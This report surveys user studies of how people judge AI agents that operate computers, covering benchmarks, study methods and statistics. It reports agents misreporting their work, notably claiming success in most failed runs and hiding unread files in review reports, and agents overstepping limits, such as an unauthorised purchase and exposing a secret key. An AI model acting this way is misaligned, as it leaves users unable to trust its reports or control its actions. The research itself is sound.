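# How people judge AI agents that operate a computer: what user studies show

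## What a person sees when an agent uses a computer, and what there is to judge

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates a web browser or desktop much as a person does, by clicking, typing and scrolling. It relies on a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text (and, in these systems, images) to continue whatever input it receives in a fitting way. People describe a task in ordinary language, such as filing an expenses claim or buying a ticket, and the agent works through the websites and applications for them. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), XLANG Lab, a University of Hong Kong research group that builds tests for such agents, lists Anthropic's Claude Cowork, OpenAI's Codex and the open-source OpenClaw as examples.

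A person who gives an agent a task still has to decide whether the agent did it properly. Researchers study this by asking participants to watch agents work, allow or refuse their actions, and check their output. What participants can judge depends on what they can see, which depends on how the agent works.

### The loop

The agent's software takes a screenshot, or reads the structure of the page (its buttons, fields and labels) as text, and passes it to the model. The model produces reasoning and an action, such as a click at a certain point on the screen. The software carries out the action, then captures the screen or page again and passes the result to the model. This repeats until the model produces a closing message or the run reaches a step limit.

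*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) distinguishes the model, the environment and the "harness". The model proposes actions, and those actions change the environment. The harness is the software between them that executes the actions, stores the history, holds the passwords and pauses for approval. It also contains the controls the user sees, so two products with the same model can give people quite different things to judge.

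A person watching the screen may not see everything an agent does. Some harnesses let the model send several actions at once. In XLANG Lab's tests, Claude Opus 4.8 with this setting made about 482 tool calls per task in 103 steps, or four to five actions between one look at the screen and the next. Agents also type terminal commands, which made up 24.7% of actions across the models in the same analysis, compared with 27.4% for clicks. A command that changes a file in the background may show nothing on the screen.

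### Buying a museum ticket

Suppose a user types, "Buy me the cheapest adult ticket for Saturday afternoon that includes the special exhibition." Depending on the product, she may have up to five things to look at.

Before the agent starts, she may see a plan: open the museum's site, choose Saturday, choose an adult ticket with the exhibition, and pay with the saved card. Plan review means reading this list and editing it if necessary. She might notice that the plan has no step for comparing prices.

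While the agent works, the user can watch its browser in a live view. She might see a calendar open on the wrong month, or a donation box that the site has ticked in advance. The pre-ticked box is a dark pattern, a design that steers users into choices they would not otherwise make. If she dislikes what she sees, she can take over by stopping the agent and operating the page herself.

Before paying, the agent may pause for an action confirmation, asking her whether to pay the museum €24. She can judge only what the request contains, so a request that gives the price but not the date won't help her catch a wrong date. Agents also don't always pause. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) cite a case in which OpenAI's agent Operator made an unauthorised purchase without the user's confirmation.

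After the run there is the trace, a readable record of the plan, actions, stated reasons, screenshots and summaries. Products differ in how much they display, and research interfaces such as Microsoft's Magentic-UI display a good deal. The raw record is longer still. For each step, *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) stores the screenshot, the reasoning text, the action and measurements such as the step's duration.

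The final answer comes last and may be a single sentence, such as "The ticket for Saturday at 14:00 is booked." It is the easiest part to read but the weakest evidence that the task was done, because the model that did the work also wrote it. Zhu and Cai insist that a check should compare the state of the world with what the user asked for, rather than ask the model whether it succeeded. For the ticket, that means opening the museum's email to check the booking.

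### Four questions about the same run

"Did the agent do well?" sounds like one question and is really four.

The simplest thing to judge is whether the result is right. It is right if the email contains the cheapest Saturday afternoon ticket that includes the exhibition. If Saturday has sold out, the agent should tell the person and buy nothing. Epoch AI notes that about 8% of the tasks in OSWorld, the best-known test of computer-use agents, are impossible by design, and the agent is supposed to report that they can't be done.

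An agent can get the right result without taking sound steps. It may have bought the first ticket on the page without ever opening the price list. That ticket happened to be the cheapest, but next week the same habit will cost money. OSWorld checks only the final state of the machine, so its score doesn't reflect whether the steps were sound. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) instead scores intermediate goals, more than 2,800 of them across about 300 tasks. Claude Opus 5 gets 75.7% on it, compared with 83.4% on OSWorld. The two percentages count different things, so the gap doesn't directly measure lucky successes, but it shows how much a score can depend on what is being judged.

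An agent can also cause harm while doing its task. It could buy the correct ticket but also sign the user up for a paid membership, or obey a prompt injection, which is text planted in a page for an agent to mistake for an instruction. Benchmark runs include real examples of harm. XLANG Lab describes an agent that successfully uploaded a software project but exposed a secret access key in one of the files. Another noticed that the disk had about 398 MB free, downloaded 372 MB of audio anyway and filled the disk. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) grades completion and trust separately for reasons like this, and a run can count toward one grade without being measured for the other.

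Only the user can judge whether the work suits her wishes. If she asks for an afternoon ticket, one for 12:30 qualifies, but she may have meant after lunch. The cheapest ticket may be non-refundable. A careful assistant would ask her, and XLANG Lab lists guessing instead of asking among the typical failures of current agents. Its benchmark can test this only with a simulated user who knows a few fixed facts about the task, and only 6 of its 108 tasks are labeled as testing it.

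An agent's purchase can be correct, badly done, harmless and unwelcome at the same time. If a study asks participants for a single rating of it, two people may give different scores even if they agree about everything that happened.

### How well agents perform in late 2026

OSWorld consists of 361 short jobs on a real desktop, which take a person a median of about two minutes. Zhu and Cai recall that in the original study the best agent scored below 12.2% and people scored 72.4%. Agents have long since passed that human score. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results as of August, lists Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% and the leading system at 90.2%.

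Longer work is another story. OSWorld 2.0 has 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, and each has some 27 checkpoints on average. It comes with two scores that readers easily confuse. If $s_i$ is the share of the available credit that an agent earns on task $i$, and there are $N$ tasks, then, in the notation of *RSIAgent* (2026),

$$\text{Partial} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i, \qquad \text{Full} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{s_i = 1\}.$$

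The partial score gives credit for unfinished work. The full-completion score (the "binary" score on most leaderboards) counts a task only if every checkpoint passes. Epoch AI charts the full-completion score.

Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard and Steel.dev's list of published results each give both scores. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page covers the newest models, but it gives only partial scores, and these are for a successor version, OSWorld 2.1.

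| Test | Agent | Full completion | Partial score | Listed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0, at launch in June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | *OSWorld 2.0* |
| OSWorld 2.0, highest row in November | Claude Opus 5 | 44.3% | 77.7% | Snorkel AI |
| OSWorld 2.0, second row, same model and effort | Claude Opus 5 | 31.4% | 68.3% | Snorkel AI |
| OSWorld 2.0, with modified tasks and grading | Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Steel.dev |
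| OSWorld 2.1, offline set | Claude Fable 5.2 | not given | 89.3% | Anthropic |
| OSWorld 2.1, offline set | GPT-6 Astra | not given | 79.5% | Anthropic |

These rows do not form a ranking. Snorkel AI doesn't explain the 13-point gap between its two rows for Opus 5. Steel.dev warns that the June and August releases differ in tasks and grading, and that some companies report only the offline subset, 82 of the 108 tasks. The OSWorld 2.1 figures are Anthropic's own. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, but IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) gives no OSWorld score for it.

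The gap between the two scores matters more to a human judge than the ranking does. In its highest row, Opus 5 finished 44.3% of tasks and earned 77.7% of the credit overall, so the tasks it did not finish must have earned about 60% of their credit on average. Such a run leaves a form with most fields correct or a report with most figures in place, and someone has to find what is wrong.

### When the agent reports success and has failed

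It would help if agents reported their failures. Kumar and colleagues ran an agent built on the model qwen3.7-plus through the 361 OSWorld tasks, and it fully solved 290. Of the 71 failures, 64 ended with a claim of success, and 61 of those claims mentioned no obstacle. Six other attempts ran out of steps, and a content filter stopped one. The agent never declared failure, although the harness gave it an explicit way to do so.

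The agent claimed success at the end of 331 runs, and 267 of those claims (80.7%) were true. Its success rate over all runs was 80.3%, so a user who read "done" at the end knew almost nothing more about whether the task had succeeded than she did before the run began.

Kumar and colleagues found no evidence of strategic deception. The trace often showed problems more openly than the closing message did. In one failed run, the agent wrote "Wait, I've been going in circles" in its reasoning and then marked the task as done. Similar phrases appeared in 83% of failed runs but also in 45% of successful ones, so a reader who treated every such phrase as a sign of failure would reject many successful runs.

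The 90% rate comes from one agent on short tasks. In *EngiWorld* (2026), a test with professional engineering software, the agent declared the task complete in only 37.0% of the failed runs through the graphical interface, while 55.3% hit the turn limit. An agent that runs out of turns can't claim to have finished, which probably explains much of the difference. *Experience Rot* (2026) counts 347 false reports in 348 failed runs, but its agents were working from outdated experience of their tools. The count is also rough, because it comes from searching the last message for words such as "done" and "scheduled".

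Agents that work on files and code rather than through a screen also give misleading reports. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to review sets of files and checked the transcripts to see which files each model had opened. In 67.9% of runs the agent left at least one file unread, and in 80.4% of those runs the final report misled the user, either by claiming a complete review or by not mentioning the unread files. These reports misled users about the steps the agent took rather than the result, and a user who looked only at the finished review could not have detected this.

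### Trust, reliance and the trouble with rare errors

Trust is an attitude. In their 2004 review of trust in automation, John Lee and Katrina See defined it as the expectation that an agent will help a person reach her goals when she is uncertain and vulnerable. Reliance is how she acts on the agent's work, such as whether she accepts the ticket, opens the email to check it, corrects the date or refuses the payment. Trust and reliance can differ. Someone in a hurry may accept work from an agent she distrusts, and someone who reports high trust may still check every booking out of habit. Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the agent is on the task at hand. For example, a person with calibrated trust would let the agent look up opening hours but check the calendar herself if the agent tends to make mistakes with calendars.

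Research on older kinds of automation gives some reason to expect that people will find this hard. One problem is automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of looking and thinking for oneself. In a flight simulation by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999), participants with a highly but not perfectly reliable aid missed events that it failed to flag, and some followed its advice even when correct instruments contradicted it. People can also lose situation awareness, their grasp of what is going on and what will happen next. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris (1995) found that people who had left a navigation decision to full automation understood the situation less well than people who had made it by hand, and took longer to decide once the automation failed. Neither experiment involved anything like a language model, so new studies are needed to test whether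 the effects carry over to someone watching an agent buy tickets.

If they do carry over, better agents will not necessarily be easier to judge. When most runs succeed, a user who accepts everything is usually right and gets little practice at spotting mistakes. Agents can also now attempt long tasks, which leave users hundreds of steps to read.

It also matters whether the remaining errors fall into a pattern. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that over 24 months of releases, accuracy had risen but reliability, which for them includes consistency and predictability, had improved only slightly. To measure how consistent outcomes are, they run each task several times and average $(2\hat{p}-1)^2$ over all tasks, where $\hat{p}$ is the share of successful runs on a task. An agent that always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and always fails on the tenth scores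 1, while an agent that succeeds nine times in ten on every task scores 0.64, though both are 90% accurate. A user can learn which task to keep for herself with the first agent but not with the second, which might fail on any task.

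## How the studies are run and what their measures can show

To test whether people notice when an agent fails without any sign of it, researchers have to show them failures, know which runs failed, and record what each person did. Studies have done this in different ways, and each method limits what researchers can conclude from the results.

### Live agents, recordings and hidden researchers

The most natural way to run a study is to give participants a working agent. Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, had 31 people use Operator, from OpenAI, or Manus, both commercial agents that can control a computer. Because participants used the real products, they also saw real failures, and 14 of the 31 ran into at least one operational error, such as a website that blocked the agent as a suspected bot. The drawback is that each participant judges a different run. If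 one participant catches a mistake and another misses a different one, the first mistake may simply have been easier to see.

Studies of live agents also lose session time to failed or unfinished runs. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI with twelve people in each. In the first, which used the live system, some runs hit technical errors or ran out of time, leaving only nine attempts at one task and ten at another to score.

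Showing participants a recording of an agent avoids long waits and varying output. For this reason, the 22 participants in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) oversaw Operator by watching videos of it, which they could pause. The researchers counted letting the video play as approval and skipping the task as disagreement. But participants can't take over from a video, and someone who lets it play may just be watching, not approving the agent's actions.

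In a Wizard-of-Oz study, a researcher secretly plays the agent. Cheng, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the Design Space of User Experience for Computer Use Agents*, put the participant and the researcher in separate rooms, joined by a video call. The participant typed a request into a chat window. The researcher then moved the mouse around a mock website and pressed a shortcut key to post a "task completed" message. Participants learned only at the end that a person had been playing the agent. This method lets the designer control what goes wrong and when. But a person clicking through a script has human timing and habits, so the method is better suited to studying what people want from an agent than how well they catch a real one's mistakes.

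In their second and third studies, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues used recordings of real agent runs but wrote the summaries, checklists and highlights by hand. They ticked off a requirement if the agent's record said it had been met, even if that was false, to imitate a tool that accepts the agent's claims. They acknowledge that a fully automated version would add its own mistakes.

### Where the errors and the tasks come from

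Those second and third studies used real errors that Magentic-UI had made on questions from AssistantBench, a test set of web research tasks with known answers. Such errors are the kind people will face, but someone has to decide what counts as an error. During the second study, the researchers realised that "insufficient information" was a defensible verdict on several tasks, and the first author had to decide which ones before the analysis.

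Researchers can avoid that argument by planting errors. Tang and colleagues built a separate website for each of 16 dark patterns. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) planted defects in the work of a coding agent, which edits program files rather than operating a screen. Their study belongs here because it used more measurement instruments than any of the others. Some of the defects made a visible check fail, while "silent" ones passed the check, so participants had to find them on their own.

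When researchers plant errors in a task, every participant faces the same problem and the researchers know the right answer. But they also decide how hard the problem is. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants resolved 8% of the silent defects in the hardest task and 75% in the easiest. An average over such tasks depends heavily on which ones the researchers include.

Researchers must also choose between assigning tasks and letting participants bring their own. People have a reason to care about their own tasks, but only they know what they wanted, so the researcher has no correct answer to check the result against. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study used three assigned tasks, followed by one the participant chose. Shome and colleagues set the general task and let participants choose the details. Participants planned a holiday to a place they picked, made slides on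 their own topic, or looked for a good use of $2,000. The researchers had checked beforehand that the agents could do these tasks, so most participants' success is little evidence of how they would do on harder ones.

### In the laboratory or over Zoom

Over Zoom, a researcher sees the participant's shared screen, hears her voice and may see her face. The researcher can record when she pauses, scrolls through the trace or moves the pointer towards the stop button, but can't see a second monitor or a phone on her desk. Most importantly, the researcher can't see where on the screen she is looking. If the live view is on the left and the agent's plan is on the right, a webcam can show that her eyes moved but not reliably what she read.

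In a laboratory, researchers can give every participant the same computer with the software already installed, and they can attach sensors. Over Zoom, they can include people who live far away, and participants can stay in their own rooms, which is closer to how they would use an agent.

In a 2007 study of ordinary software, Morten Andreasen and colleagues found that moderated remote sessions were virtually equivalent to conventional laboratory tests at finding usability problems. Participants who worked alone and reported problems themselves found fewer. The study counted problems with an interface, not errors that a person supervising an agent missed, so it supports using Zoom to learn what confuses people more than it supports claims about attention. When Tang and colleagues describe participants shifting their attention between two panels, for example, they rely on what they could observe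 during the call and what participants told them afterwards.

### What participants say

In a think-aloud session, participants say what they are thinking as they work. A researcher can hear that someone accepted a result because "the steps look fine", a reason that clicks alone would not reveal. But talking can change behaviour. Shome and colleagues' interviewer periodically asked participants what they thought was happening and what they expected next. People who have to answer such questions may follow the agent more closely than they would alone.

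Tang and colleagues avoided think-aloud for this reason and interviewed participants after each task instead. For tasks done without an agent, the researchers replayed the session recording before the interview. The drawback is recall bias, since people may remember reasons they didn't have at the time. Think-aloud also affects timing. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' second study, the recorded times include talking and filling in answers, while in the third, timing stopped when the participant submitted her verdict, so the two studies' times are not comparable.

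Most of the studies also used semi-structured interviews, in which the researcher has a list of topics but can follow up on what participants say. Researchers then analyze the transcripts using thematic coding, in which they attach a short label (a code) to each relevant passage and group the codes into themes. A participant in Shome and colleagues' study said, "I'd like a pause button if it's going off the rails." The researchers treated this as a wish for control during the run and placed it under a broader theme about agents that don't fit the ways different people like to collaborate.

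Two people may code the same passage differently, so a check by a second coder helps. Dissanayake and colleagues had a second author independently code 24% of their material, and the two agreed on 75% of it. They also report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck. In its basic form,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement that chance alone would produce. A kappa of 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Theirs was 0.632, on a weighted version that gives partial credit for near misses. Cheng and colleagues' check was gentler. The second author reviewed labels that the first had already assigned to 103 quotes, and would have changed 19 of them before discussion. Reviewing someone's labels makes agreement easier than starting from a blank page.

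Questionnaires make answers easier to compare. The System Usability Scale has ten statements about how easy a system is to use. Users rate each one from 1 to 5, and the ratings are converted into a score from 0 to 100, which isn't a percentage. The score doesn't measure oversight, so an interface that never interrupts users may be pleasant to use and still let every mistake through. NASA-TLX measures workload, covering mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. Dissanayake and colleagues used it after every task, whereas Tang and colleagues based their conclusions about mental load on interviews.

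A questionnaire can also reveal a study's purpose to participants. Tang and colleagues hid their interest in dark patterns, but after each task they asked participants whether they had noticed any manipulation. An alert participant could probably have guessed the purpose by the second task.

### What participants do

Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish three kinds of oversight. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully people think they checked. Behavioural oversight is what they visibly did to check, such as reading the code or running a test. Effective oversight is whether they found and fixed the planted defect. A study that measures only one kind can't show the other two.

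Intervention logs record behaviour such as pauses, refusals, takeovers, edits to a plan and questions to the agent. They are exact and easy to collect, but a log without interventions is hard to interpret. The person may have checked everything and found no problems, or may not have been paying attention. The amount of typing can also be misleading. Participants in the coding study spent about 62% of the task time without typing when they resolved a silent defect, compared with about 43% when they missed it. They may have been reading and thinking when they weren't typing.

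They also took longer, 10.8 minutes on average compared with 5.8. Participants had to fix any defect they found, which may explain part of the difference, so the longer times don't show that slower review catches more errors.

Eye tracking records fixations, the moments when the gaze rests on one spot, and saccades, the jumps between them. It can show whether someone looked at a warning, but not whether they understood it. Dissanayake and colleagues tracked participants' gaze with smart glasses and found that it was not a reliable marker of good oversight. Across all silent-defect tasks, people made fewer fixations per minute when they resolved the defect (147) than when they missed it (167). The pattern reversed in a within-person comparison of the 16 participants who had resolved one silent defect and missed another, with about seven more fixations per minute in the resolved task.

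Physiological signals were no more useful. The researchers discarded the pulse readings from the glasses as too noisy. Heart and breathing measures from a smartwatch did not reliably differ between correct and defective work, or between defects people resolved and defects they missed. Bodily arousal mostly fell during the session, probably because participants were getting used to the laboratory.

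### Comparing people with themselves

In a within-participants design, each person experiences every condition. Some people read everything and others skim, and comparing each person's results with their own removes much of that difference. A between-participants design, which gives each condition to different people, needs a larger sample to achieve the same precision.

The order of conditions can affect participants' judgments because they learn, get tired, and may stay suspicious for the rest of the session after one glaring failure. Researchers therefore counterbalance, varying the order so that no condition always comes first. For three conditions, a Latin square uses the orders ABC, BCA and CAB, so that each condition appears once in each position. Counterbalancing spreads the effects of practice evenly across conditions but doesn't remove them. In the coding study, the share of silent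 defects that participants resolved rose from 27.8% in the first round to 51.4% in the second, after they had seen their first-round results.

Even when each participant tries every condition, the conditions may differ in other ways. Tang and colleagues' participants did eight tasks alone and eight with Operator, but nobody met the same dark pattern in both conditions. The results for any single pattern therefore compare different people, and the published percentages are consistent with groups of ten to twelve. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' second study, each participant tried all three summary designs, but each design had its own tasks, so a design could look better because its tasks were easier. Their third study balanced tasks across conditions and recruited new participants.

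### Catching errors and raising false alarms

When participants judge results as right or wrong, two rates describe how well they do:

$$\text{Error-detection rate } D = \frac{\text{wrong results rejected}}{\text{all wrong results}}$$

$$\text{False-rejection rate } F = \frac{\text{correct results rejected}}{\text{all correct results}}$$

For harmful actions, the same formulas apply with "harmful" in place of "wrong" and "harmless" in place of "correct".

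Accuracy, the share of all judgements that are right, mixes the two rates. Imagine 100 runs, of which 10 are wrong. Anna accepts everything. She is right about the 90 correct runs, so her accuracy is 90%, but she catches none of the wrong ones. Ben reads the traces. He rejects 8 of the 10 wrong runs, but also 12 of the 90 correct ones. He is right about 8 + 78 = 86 runs, so his accuracy is 86%, lower than Anna's.

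| Reviewer | Detection rate | False-rejection rate | Accuracy if 10% are wrong | Accuracy if 50% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0% | 0% | 90% | 50% |
| Ben | 80% | 13.3% | 86% | 83.3% |

Ben stops 8 errors and raises 12 false alarms. Leaving aside the time he spends reading, he is more useful if an average error would have been more than one and a half times as bad as an average false alarm. That is surely true if the error is a wrong flight booking, but it may not be if the error is in a list of restaurants.

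The last column shows why accuracy in a study does not carry over to daily life. Researchers include many errors so that they have enough to count. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' work, two thirds of the answers were wrong in the second study and half in the third. Ben's two rates are the same in both accuracy columns, but his accuracy is lower than Anna's in the first and much higher in the last.

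In practice Ben's rates would probably change too, because people find rare things harder to spot. In a 2005 visual-search experiment by Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner, observers missed about 7% of targets when they appeared in half of the images and about 30% when they appeared in one image in a hundred. Searching a picture differs from checking an agent's work, but the result is a reason to expect people to catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare.

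Some studies can't show how often people would stop a harmless run. Tang and colleagues measured how often people escaped manipulation, but every website they used contained a dark pattern. Abandoning a task counted as avoiding the pattern, so a participant who refused almost everything would have scored close to perfectly.

### How much 24 judgements can tell

If twelve participants each judge two wrong results, there are 24 chances to catch an error. Suppose they catch 12, for a detection rate of 50%. Another twelve people might have caught 9 or 15. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty: a method that produces such intervals will, in the long run, capture the true value about 95% of the time. For a share $\hat{p}$ out of $n$ judgements, a common approximation is

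$$\hat{p} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}} = 0.50 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{24}} \approx 0.50 \pm 0.20.$$

The interval runs from 30% to 70%, so the data don't show whether people miss most errors or catch most of them. With 240 judgements, the interval would shrink to between 44% and 56%.

Comparing two interfaces is harder still. With 24 judgements of each and detection near 50%, the margin of error on the difference is about 28 percentage points, so even a 25-point improvement would be hard to distinguish from chance. The formula also assumes that judgements are independent, but judgements by the same person or of the same task tend to be similar, which usually makes the real uncertainty larger.

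An effect size shows how large a difference is compared with the ordinary variation between results. For two separate groups of judgements, Hedges' $g$ is

$$g = \left(1-\frac{3}{4(n_1+n_2-2)-1}\right)\frac{\bar{x}_1-\bar{x}_2}{s},$$

where $\bar{x}_1$ and $\bar{x}_2$ are the group averages, $s$ is the pooled standard deviation (the typical spread within the groups), and the factor in front corrects a small upward bias in small samples. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' third study, correct rejections of wrong answers took 229.6 seconds on average with the new interface and 270.8 with the old one. The difference of 41 seconds is about two thirds of the spread of 62 seconds, and after the correction $g$ is −0.65. By convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The 95% interval for this effect extends slightly past zero, however, so the data do not rule out that the new interface saved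 no time at all.

Some studies report p-values instead. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no real difference. Researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. Running more tests makes a false positive more likely, and three independent tests have about a 14% chance of producing at least one significant result when no real difference exists. Shome and colleagues compared their two agents on three tasks without adjusting for this, and they say their study was too small to detect modest differences.

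### The main studies side by side

| Study | Participants | Setting | Agent | Task | Main measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, study 1 | 12 technology employees | In person | Live Magentic-UI | Three assigned web tasks at once, then one of their own | Correct completion, think-aloud, usability, interview |
| Same, study 2 | 12 technology employees, 8 of them from study 1 | In person | Recorded Magentic-UI runs with handmade summaries | Judge nine answers, six of them wrong | Accuracy, time, preference, think-aloud |
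| Same, study 3 | 12 other technology employees | 10 in person, 2 remote | Recorded Magentic-UI runs, half with handmade aids | Judge eight answers, four of them wrong | Accuracy, time, confidence |
| Tang and colleagues | 22 adults | Zoom | Recorded Operator runs | 16 tasks on mock websites, eight alone and eight overseeing | Avoidance and awareness of dark patterns, interview |
| Shome and colleagues | 31 people new to agents | Zoom | Live Operator and Manus | Two tasks: holiday, slides or budget | Usability, think-aloud, interview |
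| Cheng and colleagues | 20 technology employees | Two rooms, video call | A researcher playing the agent | Six tasks on a mock shopping or rental site | Think-aloud, coded quotes |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 people with basic Python or better | Laboratory | Coding agent with planted defects | Six programming tasks | Defects fixed, logs, gaze, body signals, workload |

In some other studies, people compare two agents and vote for the better one.

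### Whom the results describe

In four of the seven rows, the participants were employees of large technology companies, and nearly all of them had already used agents or at least seen them at work. Recruiting more widely made the samples only somewhat more varied. Tang and colleagues found participants through social media and word of mouth, and 21 of their 22 had at least a bachelor's degree. Shome and colleagues used social media and Prolific, a website for recruiting study participants. Their participants were new to agents, but most used chatbots often, and 23 of the 31 were men. Participants in the coding study were between 19 and 35 and had to be able to work without prescription glasses because of the eye tracker.

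People who work in technology may know more about how agents fail, or they may be readier to trust them, so it isn't clear which way this skews the results. In the coding study, programming skill was associated with catching silent defects, but experience with agents was not. If the same is true when agents operate a computer, an accountant who has never seen an agent may check its expenses claim better than an engineer who uses one daily. None of the studies in the table tests this.

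The stakes in these studies are also low. Tang and colleagues' participants shopped with invented personal details, and Cheng and colleagues' participants used mock websites. Nobody lost money to a wrong click, which could make participants careless. Low stakes could also make them too strict, because they lose nothing by abandoning a purchase they never wanted.

Instructions probably matter more. In their second and third studies, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked "Is this result correct?" about every answer. This prompted participants to look for errors, and a user at home gets no such prompt. In the third study, participants could also use the web freely, and many checked the answer by doing the task themselves. Several said they would not make that effort in everyday life. For these reasons, and because half the answers were wrong, detection rates from this kind of study are more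 likely to be too high than too low, although a soft limit of five minutes per task tends to lower them.

There is still a good case for small studies. If a problem affects a share $q$ of users, the chance of seeing it at least once among $n$ randomly chosen participants is $1-(1-q)^n$. With twelve participants, that is 93% for a problem that affects one user in five. Shome and colleagues defend their sample by citing research which found that interviews commonly reach saturation, the point where new ones stop adding new themes, after 12 to 24 people. They also note that twelve is the most common sample size in papers at CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction, but a sample size can be common without being adequate. For finding out what can go wrong and hearing people explain why they accepted a bad result, a dozen careful sessions can be more informative than a thousand survey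 answers.

Small studies are much worse at finding rare problems and at estimating how common a problem is. A study with 12 participants has only a 46% chance of revealing a problem that affects one user in twenty. If 3 of the 12 mention a problem, the 95% interval for the share of similar users who have it runs from about 5% to 57%, and even that assumes everyone with the problem would have mentioned it.

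## What people expect of an agent and where it disappoints them

Shome and colleagues wanted to know whether newcomers could get what companies advertise from an AI agent. They collected the marketing claims of 102 products sold as AI agents and sorted them into three kinds: orchestration, where the agent operates other software for the user; creation, where it makes something, such as slides or a website; and insight, where it finds information and gives advice. Of the 102 products, 98 offered to find information, while only 18 offered to operate an interface directly.

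The user study had three tasks, one for each kind: the holiday for orchestration, the slides for creation and the $2,000 budget for insight. Participants had 20 minutes per task.

The researchers write that participants were "generally able" to complete their tasks, but give no success rate. They labeled the transcripts by outcome, from a result that needed no changes to no progress, but don't report how many sessions got each label. So a "completed" task could be a finished set of slides or a draft that needed heavy editing.

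Participants mostly liked the agents. These are their average scores on the System Usability Scale:

| Task | Operator | Manus | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday | 88.8 | 78.0 | 0.043 |
| Budget | 84.2 | 71.2 | 0.184 |
| Slides | 69.8 | 90.6 | 0.012 |

A common correction for running three tests lowers the significance threshold to about 0.017, and only the slides result meets it. The likely cause is that Operator tried to use presentation websites, which required a login or blocked it, while Manus could write the slides directly in HTML, the code behind web pages.

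Participants rated both agents generously even when tasks failed, so high scores don't show that the work was good. None of the participants had used an agent before, so novelty may also have raised the scores. Despite the high scores, the researchers found five barriers: the agents didn't behave as users expected, acted as if users already trusted them, suited only one style of collaboration, produced too much text and were poor at assessing their own progress.

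### Guessing how the agent works

A mental model is a person's idea of how a system works, what it can do and what the user has to provide. First-time users of an agent have to build one largely by guessing. One participant thought he had to supply source material for his slides, and was delighted when the agent did the research itself. Others planned to go step by step and typed only the first step, which the agent treated as the whole task. Still others wrote long, detailed requests because they felt the first message had to be perfect.

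The clearest misunderstanding arose when Operator, while making slides, kept asking users to take over and sign in to Google Slides. It needed only the login and would then have carried on, but some users thought it was asking them to make the slides themselves, and one woman complained, "you're throwing the job back at me."

People also invent explanations for an agent's behavior. A man who noticed how many progress reports Manus wrote wondered whether hiding them would make it faster. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Unintended Consequences in Human-GUI Agent Collaboration for Web Browsing*, interviewed a master's student whose agent had an adjustable pause between steps. The student expected a longer pause to give the agent more time to think and make it more precise. Instead, the agent began doing tasks in needlessly complicated ways, such as opening a menu to run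 a program as administrator.

A wrong mental model can also lead people to blame the wrong thing. When Operator got stuck on a website, it usually froze without an error message. Participants in Shome and colleagues' study blamed the website, their computers' security settings or their own mistakes. One said he hadn't realised Operator was failing and suspected his own ignorance. A user who blames herself won't count the failure against the agent, so her rating will be too generous. The woman who thought Operator was refusing to work probably judged it too harshly.

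The agents did little to correct such ideas because they often couldn't tell that they were stuck. One participant watched Operator "circling" on a task it didn't have the access to complete, and later regretted not stepping in to troubleshoot. Another wanted courses within his budget, and Manus suggested ones that didn't exist. He would have preferred it to admit that it didn't know.

### Why a finished task can be hard to judge

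A user may notice when an agent freezes, but a finished result can be harder to judge. One participant asked for slides about bats and got a stream of bat pictures with very little text. An expert on bats might have been able to give a talk from them, but he couldn't. Whether the slides were a success depended on how much the speaker knew about bats, but he hadn't told the agent and it hadn't asked.

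People often don't know their own requirements until they see a result that violates them. When an agent chose a hotel room without asking, a man planning a trip realised that he cared whether it had one bed or two and whether it overlooked the pool or the plaza. He trusted the agent less afterwards, although it had made no factual error. Other participants wanted "better images" in their slides, or flights that balanced airline miles, stops and departure times. They found it easier to recognise what they wanted than to describe it, and many preferred to pick the flights themselves.

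Users sometimes can't judge an agent's answer because they don't know the subject well, and a long, confident answer looks much the same to them whether it is right or wrong. Participants praised the agents for being comprehensive but had little time to check the answers in a 20-minute session. One man proposed planning his trip by hand first and then comparing the results, which would test the agent well but save him no work.

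One woman was surprised that the agent Manus had built her slides in HTML. A user who has never edited HTML can't easily tell whether she will be able to change the slides later, even if they look fine on the screen. Corrections could also be slow. Another participant asked for one block of text to be removed, and this seemed to him to take longer than creating the other seven slides. Several people thought it would be quicker to start again than to ask for changes.

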